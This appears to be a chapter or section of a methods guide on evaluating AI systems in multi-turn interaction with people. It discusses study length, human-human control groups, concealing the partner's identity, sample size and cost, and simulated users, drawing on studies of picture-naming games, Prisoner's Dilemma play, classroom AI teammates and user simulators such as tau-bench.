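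The researchers suggest that partners need to see the figures in compatible ways, as two people or two copies of one model do, but a person and a model may not. The experiment doesn't establish this, because other explanations also fit. The mixed pairs in the first experiment started 27 percentage points below the human pairs, so they had fewer successful descriptions to build on. GPT-5 may also have had trouble seeing the pictures, which would be a problem with its vision more than with its ability as a partner. An evaluator could test this by choosing figures that mixed pairs and human pairs identify equally well in the first block. If the mixed pairs then fell behind, poor vision would be a less likely cause.

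The results also come from one task and one model, with its reasoning set to low. Jones and colleagues cite a similar 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues in which the pictures were of baskets and one player directed throughout. Even pairs of AI systems failed to form conventions in that study, and their accuracy fell over time. Jones and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Vaduguru and colleagues, who trained models to be both understood and brief. Those models formed conventions with human listeners, so mixed human-AI pairs can succeed, at least when the model does all the describing and has been trained for it.

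### Repeated games with payoffs

Repeated economic games suit this kind of evaluation because success is measured by a numerical score and each player's best move depends on how the other has behaved. The game has to last long enough for that past behavior to matter. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the game continues with probability $\delta = 0.8$, so it lasts five rounds on average.

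Suppose the partner will cooperate until the first defection and never again. A player who always cooperates can expect $30/(1-\delta) = 150$ points. One who defects from the start gets 37 in the first round and 17 in each later one, for an expected total of $37 + 17\delta/(1-\delta) = 105$. Cooperation is at least as profitable as long as

$$\delta \ge \frac{37-30}{37-17} = 0.35.$$

If the game were less likely than that to continue, even a threat of permanent punishment would not make cooperation worthwhile. The random ending also avoids a known last round, in which a player would have nothing to lose by defecting.

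Early work on language models used a fixed length of ten rounds. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did well in games that reward self-interest, but it never cooperated again after its partner defected once. It had more trouble with the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. Taking turns is a fair solution, but GPT-4 failed to match a partner who alternated. It did better when it first had to predict the partner's next move.

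That preprint used only models and scripted strategies, but Akata, Schulz and colleagues added human players in the version published in 2025. According to a passage from the article reposted on the Chinese portal NetEase, people coordinated more successfully with GPT-4 when it was prompted to predict their move first, and they more often believed that they were playing with a person. In the picture-naming study, the instructions about style strongly affected people's guesses but had much less effect on accuracy. The results may differ because Akata and colleagues' prompt concerned the partner's next move and the other concerned how messages should sound, but the two tasks differ too much to be sure.

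### A human control from the wrong experiment

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven games each, a total of 30 rounds. Most played with GPT-5.2 and some with another participant, and everyone knew which kind of partner they had.

| Partner | Chat | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 48.9% | 45.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before each game | 84.1% | 81.2% |
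| GPT-5.2 | Before each round | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| Another person | Before each round | 76.3% | 69.0% |

In the first version of their paper, from March 2026, Anwar and Georgalos compared people playing with GPT-5.2 to human pairs from a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler. They concluded that people cooperate with AI but don't trust it the way they trust each other. When they later ran their own human pairs, the conclusion no longer held. People who could chat before every round cooperated 84.7% of the time with GPT-5.2, which is lower than the 89.7% for human pairs in the 2024 experiment but higher than the 76.3% for the new human pairs.

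The two human groups played for the same nominal payoffs, but in the 2024 experiment each choice had a 10% chance of registering as its opposite. This should have made cooperation harder, yet the pairs in that experiment cooperated more, so something else must have differed. Borrowing a control from another experiment is therefore risky, because an evaluator can't rely on adjusting for such differences afterwards.

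Even the new control was not a perfect match, because the human pairs played at a different university and had 40 seconds to chat before each round, while people playing with GPT-5.2 had 120. Both players cooperated in 14 percentage points more rounds when one of them was GPT-5.2, partly because GPT-5.2 almost always began by cooperating. The participants' own cooperation was only 8.4 points higher, a borderline result, and the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that, once people can chat, they show no clear difference in how much they cooperate with GPT-5.2 and with other people.

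People may still cooperate differently with an AI than with a human. The researchers estimated which strategy best fitted each group's choices. With a human partner and chat before every round, about 40% of people seemed to play tit-for-tat and 15% seemed to cooperate unconditionally. With GPT-5.2, the estimates were 0% and 40%. The increase in unconditional cooperation could reflect more trust in the AI, but nobody asked the participants what they expected of it. Some may just have found that GPT-5.2 rarely defected first and seen no reason to punish it.

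These estimates effectively rest on fewer than 30 rounds per person, because the two strategies differ only after a defection. With chat before every round, only 16% of the rounds with GPT-5.2 came after a defection, or about five per person, compared with 46.5% without chat. Chat made the pairs more successful, but it left fewer rounds in which their strategies could be told apart.

These results also don't settle how people treat AI partners in general. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people's trust, cooperation and coordination fell in two-player games when ChatGPT took over the partner's decisions. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, people cooperated much less with GPT-5.2 when they couldn't chat with it. But no human pairs in that experiment played without chat, so it is unclear whether people would have cooperated more with each other.

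GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least 98% of the games without chat, while its human partners did so in 50% to 65%. On this measure it was more cooperative than people, and so less human-like. It also punished defections more reliably than they did. Without chat, its moves mostly fitted tit-for-tat, which suggests that it was more willing to forgive than GPT-4 had been. This is hard to confirm, because a tit-for-tat player also keeps defecting for as long as its partner does.

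### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Some effects may take more than one session to appear. *Out of sync* (Nixon, Choi and colleagues, 2026) followed 17 student teams who worked with an AI teammate in weekly chats of about ten minutes. Forty-eight students agreed to the use of their data. In nine teams, the AI questioned quick agreement and raised "what if" scenarios. In the other eight, it played a supportive role, inviting quiet members to speak and pointing out contributions others had overlooked. The AI chose when to join in and kept the same role throughout.

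After each session, students rated whether their team had combined different ideas, built on each other's ideas and dealt with disagreements. Teams with the supportive agent started with lower ratings than the others and ended with higher ones. To check whether this was chance, the researchers shuffled the two roles among the teams 10,000 times. A change as large as the real one appeared in about 1.5% of the shuffles. Positive words in students' spoken reflections changed in a similar way.

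An evaluator who stopped after the first week would have ranked the two agents in the opposite order on perceived collaboration. The extra weeks made no difference to the ranking on helpfulness, because students rated the supportive agent as less helpful in every session. Some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". How long a study needs to be can therefore depend on what it measures.

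The crossover is only suggestive evidence. It rests on four sessions, since the researchers excluded the third after a technical fault and the sixth because its task instructions were much longer. They also revised both agents after the first session, so the supportive teams' low starting point comes from an earlier version of the agent. The researchers argue that this doesn't bias the comparison, since both roles changed at the same time and in the same way. But the revision could have helped one role more than the other, in which case some of the crossover might be due to the new version rather than the passing weeks.

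The collaboration scale was also weak. Its Cronbach's alpha was 0.64, compared with an average of 0.93 for the cooperativity scale people filled in about their Hanabi partners. The collaboration scale had only three questions, so an alpha of 0.64 corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.37 between the answers to any two of them. Random noise would usually hide a difference between groups rather than create one, but it makes it less clear what changed. The task also had no outcome that the researchers could check, so the teams may have felt they were collaborating better without doing better work.

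Nixon and colleagues also suggest that the crossover may have happened because the teams bonded over an annoying teammate. The teams that found their agent least helpful did improve the most, although 17 teams are too few to separate this from the effect of the role. No team had a human in the agent's place or worked without an agent, so the study can't show whether the agents were human-like or whether similar teams would have improved without one.

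### Setting the length

Evaluators should choose the number of turns based on the behaviour they hope to see, considering what has to happen before it can appear and how often that happens. There is no standard number that makes an evaluation long enough.

| Behaviour | What has to happen first | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a missing detail | The partner leaves something out | A few turns, repeated over many short tasks |
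| Settling on shared names | The same figure comes back, with feedback | Five appearances of each figure |
| Retaliating and forgiving | The partner defects, then cooperates again | Several rounds after a defection, with no known last round |
| Learning which kind of partner to rely on | People see who did what, several times | Ten rounds or more |
| Changing how a team works | The same team meets repeatedly | Several weekly sessions |

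These starting points come from the few studies that followed each behaviour over time, so a pilot may well change them. If the necessary event happens in a share $q$ of rounds and the evaluator wants to see $m$ cases per pair, the interaction needs about

$$T = \frac{m}{q}$$

rounds. In the games with GPT-5.2 and chat before every round, $q$ was 0.16 for rounds that followed a defection. To see ten such rounds per person, the evaluator would need about 62 rounds, twice as many as each person played.

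Evaluators can often save effort by making the event more frequent. In the picture-naming game, cutting the number of figures from ten to five would make each one appear ten times in 50 rounds instead of five. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the evaluator can instruct a confederate to defect once, in the third round, and then cooperate again, both with the system and in the human-human control. Every pair then provides evidence about retaliation and forgiveness, even if it would otherwise have cooperated throughout.

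Human pairs should go through the pilot first. The evaluator can plot their behaviour block by block, see where it levels off, and run the main study at least one block past that point. By this standard, fifty rounds may have been too few for the picture-naming study, since accuracy in human pairs was still rising. Accuracy in mixed pairs was also rising, by roughly four percentage points per block. At that rate, they would have needed about six more blocks to reach the human pairs' final accuracy. The study shows that mixed pairs started lower, improved, and were still well behind after five blocks, but it can't show whether they would have caught up.

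Evaluators should also report how many turns the partners used, since a model allowed 16 turns can stop after four. They should give results for each block as well as overall, because a single average would not show the GPT-5 pairs' rise from 56% to 86%.

Longer studies take more of the participants' time and give them more chances to drop out. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 59 of the 168 students recruited did not finish, some because their partner had disconnected. Over several weeks, the system itself may also change, as the classroom agents did. If the behaviour of interest can appear within a few turns, the evaluator will usually learn more by recruiting more pairs than by keeping the same pairs for longer.

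## Running the study with human partners

Suppose an evaluator has chosen a 50-round picture-naming game and wants to know whether people judge the system to be human as often as they judge each other to be. The evaluator has to preregister the study, recruit participants, assign them partners at random, include human pairs, decide what to reveal about the partners, log every turn, survey the participants and debrief them. Mistakes in these steps tend to show up in the data, and a pilot with ten or twenty pairs is often enough to spot them.

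### Preregistering and recruiting

To preregister a study, the evaluator publishes the question, measures, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting any data. A common mistake is to register only a general question and choose the measure once the results are in. If a system matches people on each of 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one still shows a "significant" difference at the 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. A main result on a measure that the registration never mentions is a warning sign, as is a sample size that doesn't match the plan.

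Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory. Jones and colleagues registered their predictions about accuracy, length and overlap in the picture-naming study, but not their comparison of descriptions based on likeness with those based on geometry. Nixon and colleagues discovered the crossover between their two classroom agents and tested it on the same data, so they call their tests robustness checks and reserve the word "confirmation" for a future preregistered study.

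Evaluators often recruit whoever is easiest to reach and then generalise the result to everyone. The problem shows when a result reverses between subgroups. For *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) recruited 56 Hanabi players through forums, social media and advertisements. Each player had one game with a human expert and one with a new program that searches for good moves while staying close to human habits. Teams averaged 14.5 points with the expert and 17.2 with the program. But the 14 players who called themselves experts averaged 23.1 with the human expert and 19.3 with the program. The subgroups are small, but a study of experts alone would have favoured the human partner.

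Some participants also use AI. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025), which describes a Google DeepMind platform for live experiments, mentions people who paste in replies written by a language model. If this happens in a human-human control, the human baseline partly reflects another AI system's behaviour. Long, polished messages that appear all at once are a warning sign. The evaluator can disable pasting and ask participants afterwards whether they used AI, making clear that the answer won't affect their pay.

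### Assigning partners and including human pairs

The evaluator should randomise participants as they arrive, before looking for anyone's partner. Ju and Aral (2025) did this in *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration*, where people spent 40 minutes creating online advertisements with either another participant or GPT-4o. If the evaluator instead gives the AI system to anyone who can't find a human partner, people who arrive at quiet times will get the system more often, and any difference in the results might come from the participants rather than their partners. Assigning people this way will make the groups differ in arrival times or in what participants said about themselves before the task.

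Human pairs should play during the same weeks as the human-AI pairs, with the same instructions, time limits and pay. Leaving out the human pairs, or taking their data from an older study, is the most damaging mistake for a claim about human-likeness. An evaluator can spot a poor match by checking whether the two groups differ in ways the partner could not have caused, such as age or comprehension of the rules.

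Even a well-matched control can become biased when people leave. Dropout affects human pairs more than games with the system because a pair's data is lost if either person leaves. If each person independently has a 15% chance of leaving, the study loses 15% of its AI games and $1 - 0.85^2$, or about 28%, of its human pairs. The human pairs that remain will tend to be more patient, which could make them look like better partners. The evaluator should report completion rates for each condition.

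### Hiding what the partner is

To find out whether people take the system for a person, the evaluator can't tell them beforehand what it is. Jones and colleagues called the other player a "partner" and made people with an AI partner wait for a random time, as if the software were finding them a match. Ju and Aral used a simulated queue of one to five seconds. In their human condition, people waited until another participant was available.

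If matching two people takes a minute, a match within five seconds reveals that the partner is an AI system. Impatient people will also leave the human condition more often because the wait is longer. The evaluator can detect the problem by comparing waiting times between conditions, and fix it by drawing the simulated waits from the times that human pairs actually waited. The system's abilities can also reveal that it is an AI. In the advertising study, the AI agent could edit an advertisement but not submit one, whereas either member of a human pair could submit one.

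Response times need similar care. Hu and colleagues gave all their Hanabi players random usernames, turned off chat, and made their programs pause longer over harder choices. The length of the pause depended on the entropy of the program's choice,

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\ln p(a),$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability of move $a$ according to the program's own ratings of the moves. If two moves look equally good, $H$ is 0.69. If one has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, $H$ is 0.33, so the program would pause for about half as long. The pauses also hid the fact that the two programs in the study needed different amounts of computing time.

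These pauses become part of the system's behaviour. In Hanabi, for example, a partner may take a long pause as a sign that the move was difficult. Because the timing is built in, it isn't evidence that the system is human-like. Basing the pauses on recordings of human players would be safer than using a formula, since people also pause because they are distracted or unsure of the rules. If participants say they recognised the system because it answered too fast or too regularly, the pauses have failed to disguise it.

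Slowing the system down can be useful even when everyone knows it is an AI. On Deliberate Lab, faster models began to dominate group chats by replying before people could, so Qian and colleagues added a words-per-minute setting that imitates human typing speed.

### The ethics of concealment

Participants may confide in a partner, or make an effort for one, because they think it is a person. Calling an AI system a "partner" withholds the fact that it is an AI. A simulated queue is more deceptive, because it leads participants to believe that the software is looking for another human. Ju and Aral had approval from MIT's ethics committee and informed consent from their participants. But approval for 40 minutes of work on advertisements doesn't justify concealing that the partner is an AI from people who talk to it about their health for a month.

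In a more honest design, the evaluator tells everyone on the consent page that their partner may be a person or an AI system, and that they will find out which at the end. Anyone who objects can then decline to take part. But some participants will look for clues, as the interrogators in Turing's test do, instead of concentrating on the task. The evaluator should give human pairs the same warning, so that any suspicion affects both conditions. The share of people who mistake a human partner for an AI then indicates the level of suspicion. That share was 12% and 16% in the two picture-naming experiments, which gave no such warning.

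Many studies don't need to hide that the partner is an AI system. If the question is which of two systems people work with better, participants can know that both are AI without knowing which is which. In a second experiment by Hu and colleagues, expert players even knew which program was their partner in each game.

Once people have been told that their partner is an AI, there is no point in asking them whether it was human, but the evaluator can still measure task scores, message lengths and preferences. Knowing that the partner is an AI may change these too, as labels did at first in Jiang and colleagues' trust game. To check for this, the evaluator can tell a random half of the people with an AI partner beforehand and compare the two halves.

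### Logging, surveying and debriefing

For each turn, the log should contain the message or move, the time, the sender and what each player could see. For the AI system, it should also contain the exact model version, instructions, settings and raw output. *Pairit* (Ju and Aral, 2026) describes a platform that records all of this, along with every keystroke in a shared document. Evaluators who save only the finished transcript can't tell whether the partner hesitated or the server stalled. They may also miss a change in the model. A sudden shift in message length or speed on one date, in the AI games but not the human ones, suggests that the provider or the evaluator changed something.

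The order of the survey questions matters. Jones and colleagues first had people rate how helpful and adaptable their partner was, and only then asked whether it was human, how confident they were and why. Ju and Aral asked whether people had thought their partner was an AI, revealed the truth, and then asked whether it changed their view of the collaboration. If the evaluator reveals too early whether the partner is an AI, almost everyone will identify it correctly, but their reasons won't mention anything that happened in the game. Missing responses can also skew the results. In the advertising study, 85% of participants completed the survey, and people who had a bad time may be more likely to skip it. The evaluator can check for this by comparing the logs of people who did and didn't answer.

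The debriefing should tell participants what their partner was, explain why the researchers hid it, and let them withdraw their data. Students in the same department talk to each other, so early participants may warn later ones. Suspicion that rises from week to week, even in human pairs, is a sign of this. Collecting the data quickly helps, and Ju and Aral collected theirs in four days.

### Why these studies are hard to scale

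Two people have to be online at the same time, and both have to stay. According to Qian and colleagues, a single dropout can spoil a whole group's data. Their public platform had 9,195 participant entries in a year. Experimenters sent 527 attention checks and removed 393 participants. People passed 75% of the checks, which probably understates how attentive they were overall, because the platform prompts experimenters to check on those who seem inactive.

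In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, 59 of 168 recruits, or 35%, did not finish. Ju and Aral lost only 7.6% of the 2,500 people who entered their study, but they paid participants $9 each for about 46 minutes. An evaluator shouldn't assume the lower dropout rate when planning, and should pay people whose partner drops out.

Slow systems are another problem, because people won't wait long for each reply. Hu and colleagues cut the number of continuations their program simulated per move from 10,000 to 5,000 so that it could play live. They therefore tested a faster and possibly weaker program than they could have run without people waiting.

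Commercial models may also become unavailable before anyone can repeat a study. Ju and Aral used one dated version of GPT-4o in October 2024 and published their article in a journal in 2026. They point out in their paper on Pairit that other laboratories may be unable to obtain the version a published study used.

Expert partners are expensive. Hu and colleagues offered ordinary players a gift card worth $40 or $80 for a session of 45 to 60 minutes, and paid experts for waiting time as well as playing time. In the second experiment, experts earned $0.60 per point, or about $2,900 in total for 224 games. The researchers still couldn't collect enough games to test each part of their program separately.

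### What the platforms automate

Software can handle much of the technical work. *Empirica* (2020) introduced an open-source platform that groups participants, starts their games, stores the data and lets researchers watch in real time. oTree is an older platform that economists and psychologists use for strategic games. Neither platform treats an AI system as a full participant, so the evaluator has to program that part. TRAIL, which Nixon and colleagues used for their classroom study, has a built-in AI teammate.

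Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Gym*, dropped the rule that partners must take turns. A person and an agent share a workspace where either can act or send several messages in a row, and the software notifies the agent when something changes. It also measures how evenly they share the initiative. If $p_i$ is partner $i$'s share of the messages that direct the work or establish a shared understanding, the measure for two partners is

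$$H_{\text{init}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

It is 1 when both take the initiative equally, 0.72 when the split is 80 to 20, and 0 when one partner never does.

| Platform | What it automates | What the evaluator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Empirica | Grouping people, running live games, storing data | Program the task and connect an AI partner |
| oTree | Running interactive games, randomisation, exporting data | Program the task, which can take months, and connect an AI partner |
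| TRAIL | The AI teammate's personality, when it speaks, and its share of the turns (about 30%) | Keep the settings fixed throughout the study |
| Collaborative Gym | A shared workspace, messages without fixed turns, a simulated user, measures of the process and the result | Recruit users and add a human-human control |

Researchers using any of this software still have to choose a suitable human control themselves. When real users worked with agents in Collaborative Gym, Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of cases. They compared agents only with other agents, so we can't tell whether two people would have failed less often. Ju and Aral, who co-founded the company behind Pairit, acknowledge that their platform leaves ethical review, recruitment and access to models to the researcher. TRAIL can hold a teammate's settings constant, but Nixon and colleagues changed their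 teammate's settings partway through.

### A trial with 201 writers

A few hundred people can be enough for a useful study. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose replies that would help later in a conversation. They recruited 201 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, story or personal statement with an anonymous AI assistant. The assistant was the trained model, the original model, or the original model instructed to ask more questions.

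Participants first made notes on their topic, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant. They rated the assistant after every three exchanges, and at the end they rated both the document and the interaction from 1 to 10. Conversations took 28.4 minutes on average. Participants earned $10 for each one, so their pay totaled about $2,000.

The repeated ratings were worth collecting because they showed that ratings of the original model fell between the sixth and ninth exchanges, while ratings of the other two assistants rose. People finished 10.4% faster with the trained model than with the original. The share who gave their document one of the top scores was 56.9% with the trained model and 39.3% with the original. If the groups had 58 and 61 people, which would produce exactly these percentages, the difference is only borderline significant.

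A test of human-likeness would need to change some features of this design. The trial had no human pairs, so it can show which assistant people preferred but not whether any assistant behaved like a human co-author. Requiring at least eight exchanges ensured enough turns to observe, but it also meant that an assistant could not get credit for finishing in three. A notice in the interface told participants that the researchers had made the assistant's replies ten times faster. Anyone who makes such a change during a study should log when it happened, because it could affect both the ratings and the time people take.

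### How many people are enough

If 100 pairs play 50 rounds each, the evaluator has 5,000 rounds but far less than 5,000 rounds' worth of independent evidence. Mara and Tom's rounds resemble each other because the same two people play them all. Let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between pairs, and $m$ the number of rounds per pair. The design effect, the factor by which this resemblance shrinks the sample, is

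$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.2 = 10.8$, so the 5,000 rounds give about as much information as 463 independent ones. If the pairs choose the right figure 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 3.6 percentage points. An evaluator who treated every round as independent would report a margin of 1.1 points.

Extra rounds per pair barely help. If the same 100 pairs played 200 rounds each, their data would be equivalent to 490 independent rounds, while 200 pairs playing 50 rounds each would give the equivalent of 926. The value of 0.2 is only an assumption and should be replaced with an estimate from a pilot. The formula also treats any two rounds from a pair as equally similar, although in a game where people learn, neighbouring rounds are usually more alike. A simple and safe alternative is to calculate one result per pair, such as accuracy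 in the last block, and compare the pairs. If the evaluator assigned conditions to whole teams, the team is the unit of analysis, as in the classroom study, where Nixon and colleagues based their main tests on 17 teams rather than 48 students.

Hu and colleagues calculated the standard errors for the share of perfect games as if every game were independent, although each expert could play up to 20. This could make the comparison look too certain, because a few unusual experts may have played many of the games. But each expert alternated between the two programs, so differences in skill largely cancel out. Comparing the programs separately for each expert, then averaging the differences, would account for both the repeated games and the alternation.

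For the question "Was your partner a person or an AI system?", each participant gives one answer. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares who say "person" in two conditions, and $\bar p$ their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

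participants in each condition. Detecting a gap like the one in the picture-naming study, 84% for human partners against 59% for GPT-5 with instructions to sound human, takes about 50 judges per condition. If the system's rate were 74%, it would take about 260.

Jones and colleagues had 39 judges for that version of GPT-5 and 64 for human partners, which gave them roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they found. With the same numbers, they would have detected a drop from 84% to 74% only about a quarter of the time. A non-significant result in a study of this size is therefore poor evidence that a system seems as human as a person. To show that a system's rate is within 10 percentage points of 84%, an evaluator would need about 230 judges per condition, even if the system's true rate were exactly 84%.

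In the human condition, both partners can be judges, so 260 judges require 130 pairs. This assumes the two partners' answers are independent. A friendly game could make both partners more likely to say "person". If their answers have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.2 and the evaluator needs about 156 pairs.

### Testing ten versions

Each new model version needs its own judges, so an evaluator who wants to compare ten versions with people would need ten groups of judges. At the CollabLLM trial's rate, each participant would earn $10 for a half-hour session.

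| Design | Judges per condition | Participants in total | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect 84% against 59%, one shared control | 50 | 550 | $5,500 |
| Detect 84% against 74%, one shared control | 260 | 2,860 | $28,600 |
| The same, with a stricter threshold because there are ten comparisons | 440 | 4,840 | $48,400 |
| Detect 84% against 74%, with a new control for each version | 260 | 5,200 | $52,000 |

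The third design lowers the significance threshold from 5% to 0.5%, because ten comparisons are more likely than one to produce a difference by chance. An evaluator can use the same control for all ten versions only by testing them at the same time. If the versions come out over two years, people's ideas about how an AI system writes will change, so each version needs new human pairs.

These figures leave out platform fees, staff time and the cost of running the models. They also assume that everyone finishes. If 35% of recruits dropped out, as in the first picture-naming experiment, the second design would need about 4,400 recruits, and paying them all in full would cost $44,000.

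An evaluator with less money can use cheaper tests to narrow ten versions down to two. Comparing those two with people, at 260 judges per condition, takes 780 participants and costs $7,800. The evaluator can also save money by having people judge only a sample of the games and using their answers to correct an automatic judge's ratings of the rest.

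## Replacing human partners with simulated ones

A simulated partner never drops out, costs a few cents a session and can play at any hour. An evaluator could use one to narrow ten versions of a system down to two, but only if it responds like the people it replaces. In the picture-naming study, two copies of GPT-5 ended up 99% accurate, while a person and GPT-5 reached only about 70%. An evaluator who used GPT-5 to play Tom would have thought the system nearly perfect.

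### A language model as the user

To make a simulated user, the evaluator writes a prompt that describes a person, a goal and some facts. In *τ-bench*, for example, the prompt might give a customer's name, postcode and complaint. A language model uses the prompt to write an opening message, and the agent replies. After each reply, the model receives the whole conversation so far and writes the customer's next message, until the simulated customer ends the conversation. The agent never sees the prompt, so it has to get the facts by asking.

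Developers train most language models to be assistants, so when the models play users, their messages tend to be long, polite and complete. One remedy is to add a detailed profile of the user to the prompt. Another is to train the model further on records of real users, which is called fine-tuning.

*Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested fine-tuning on 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. Given the current page and the shopper's earlier actions, a model had to produce the next click, search or exit. The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, matched the shopper's action 11.86% of the time. Fine-tuning raised a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.25% to 16.67%, and to 17.26% when the training data also included reasons that another model had made up for each action.

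These very low scores may understate how human-like the choices are, because a shopping page has dozens of links and a person could just as plausibly choose any of several. Like other single-decision tests, this one can't show whether a whole simulated session would resemble a real one.

### A stand-in built from recorded games

In a game with a fixed set of moves, researchers can build a human proxy from records of play. Dizdarević and colleagues made their two-player Hanabi proxies from 101,096 games played on hanab.live. They first trained a clone to predict each player's next move from that player's history. After every pass through the data, the clone played 5,000 games with itself, and the researchers kept the version with the best average score.

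The clones still collapsed in unfamiliar positions. In a second stage, each one therefore kept playing with a copy of itself and learned from the scores, with a penalty for moving away from its original habits. This training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{play}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_C(\cdot \mid h)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h)\big),$$

where $\pi_C$ is the clone's policy, $\pi_\theta$ is the proxy's policy, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{play}}$ falls as the proxy learns to score more points. The weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much staying close to the clone matters. The penalty is

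$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_a \pi_C(a \mid h)\ln\frac{\pi_C(a \mid h)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid h)}.$$

Suppose the clone hints 70% of the time in some position and discards 30%. A proxy that does each half the time incurs a penalty of 0.08, while one that hints 99% of the time and discards 1% incurs 0.78. The penalty is therefore fairly small if the proxy only changes how often it makes each human move, but large if it almost stops making one of them.

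The second stage cut the share of games scoring 0 from 11–18% to at most 0.1%. It also raised the two proxies' average scores by 3 and 4 points, to about 23 out of 25. However, the proxies' top choice matched the human move less often than the clones' top choice did, by 3 percentage points for one proxy and 8 for the other.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the proxies still played like people. The proxies cooperated well with the clones. Their games also closely matched the human games in how much players knew, on average, about the cards they played and in how often players gave a hint when one was available (45% and 48%, compared with 47% in the human games). But a proxy could match both averages and still lack a rare convention, such as using a hint about one card to tell a partner to play another.

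The proxies also represent only players who use a published set of conventions, as all the recorded players did, so they are poor substitutes for beginners. The Overcooked players seemed to learn a partner's habits from one game to the next, but a proxy can respond only to what its partner has done so far in the current game. Dizdarević and colleagues left the final test, play with real people, for future work.

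### A conversation that the model mostly writes itself

In *X-TURING*, Wu, Wu and Zhao (2024) wanted to run a much longer Turing test without making anyone chat for hours. They gave a language model 100 turns of a real person's chat records and told it to write in the same style. The model then wrote 100 more turns between this person and an invented partner, ten on each of ten topics. A real person took over the partner's side only for the last ten turns. Volunteer judges read those ten turns beside a conversation between two people on the same topic, and said which one involved the machine.

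The pass rate is the share of judgements that were wrong, so guessing would produce 50%.

| Model | 3 turns | 10 turns | 110 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51.9% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.8% | 32.1% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-110B | 44.6% | 22.7% | 1.1% |

Part of the fall between 3 and 10 turns may have come from giving the judges more to read. That can't explain the fall between 10 and 110, because the judges read 10 turns in both cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models struggle to stay consistent over long conversations.

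The model wrote both sides of the first 100 turns, so nobody reacted when its style drifted. In chats where the partners took strict turns, Qwen-110B's messages went from 4 words longer than the imitated person's to 14 words longer. A real partner might have answered curtly and led the model to shorten its messages. The person who joined at the end also hadn't taken part in the invented conversation, so that person and the model had no shared conventions to carry over from it.

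The 110-turn results therefore show how a model chats after reading a lot of its own writing, which may differ from how it would chat after 100 turns with Tom. A few conversations of the same length with real people would show how much this matters. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the pass rates are mainly of historical interest.

### Putting people back in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues had people play the customers in all 165 *τ-bench* tasks. They recruited 451 people in the United States, in three separate groups, and each group covered every task once. The agent was always GPT-5.2. They then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

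To compare the two kinds of customer, they measured features such as the share of messages with at most three words. If a feature has the value $M$ for a model and $H$ for people, its Dice score is

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M,H)}{M+H}\times 100,$$

which is 100 when the values are equal. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were that short, compared with 29.0% of people's, so its score for this feature is $2 \times 1.0/(1.0+29.0)\times 100$, or 6.7.

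The score depends on the ratio between the two values, so small differences in rare behaviours can change it a lot. In a smaller comparison on 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a score of 0.

Zhou and colleagues averaged the Dice scores within four areas of behaviour: communication style ($D_1$), how customers give information ($D_2$), how they ask for clarification and express doubt ($D_3$), and how they react to errors ($D_4$). They combined these with two other measures in the User-Sim Index:

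$$\text{USI} = \frac{D_1+D_2+D_3+D_4+100(1-\text{ECE})+\text{Eval}}{6}.$$

The calibration error, ECE, measures the difference between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people. The researchers sorted the tasks into five levels of difficulty and averaged the absolute differences across levels, giving more weight to levels with more tasks. Eval measures how closely the simulator's answers to a questionnaire about the agent match people's.

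DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models. Its ECE was 0.119, which contributes 88.1.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | One group of people against another |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Clarification and doubt | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
| Agent's success rate, $100(1-\text{ECE})$ | 88.1 | 91.9 |
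| Questionnaire answers | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| **User-Sim Index** | **76.0** | **92.7** |

The model's average score across the six parts is 76.0. The realistic target is 92.7 rather than 100, because groups of people also differ from each other. Communication style accounts for about 7 of the 16.7 points between the model and that target.

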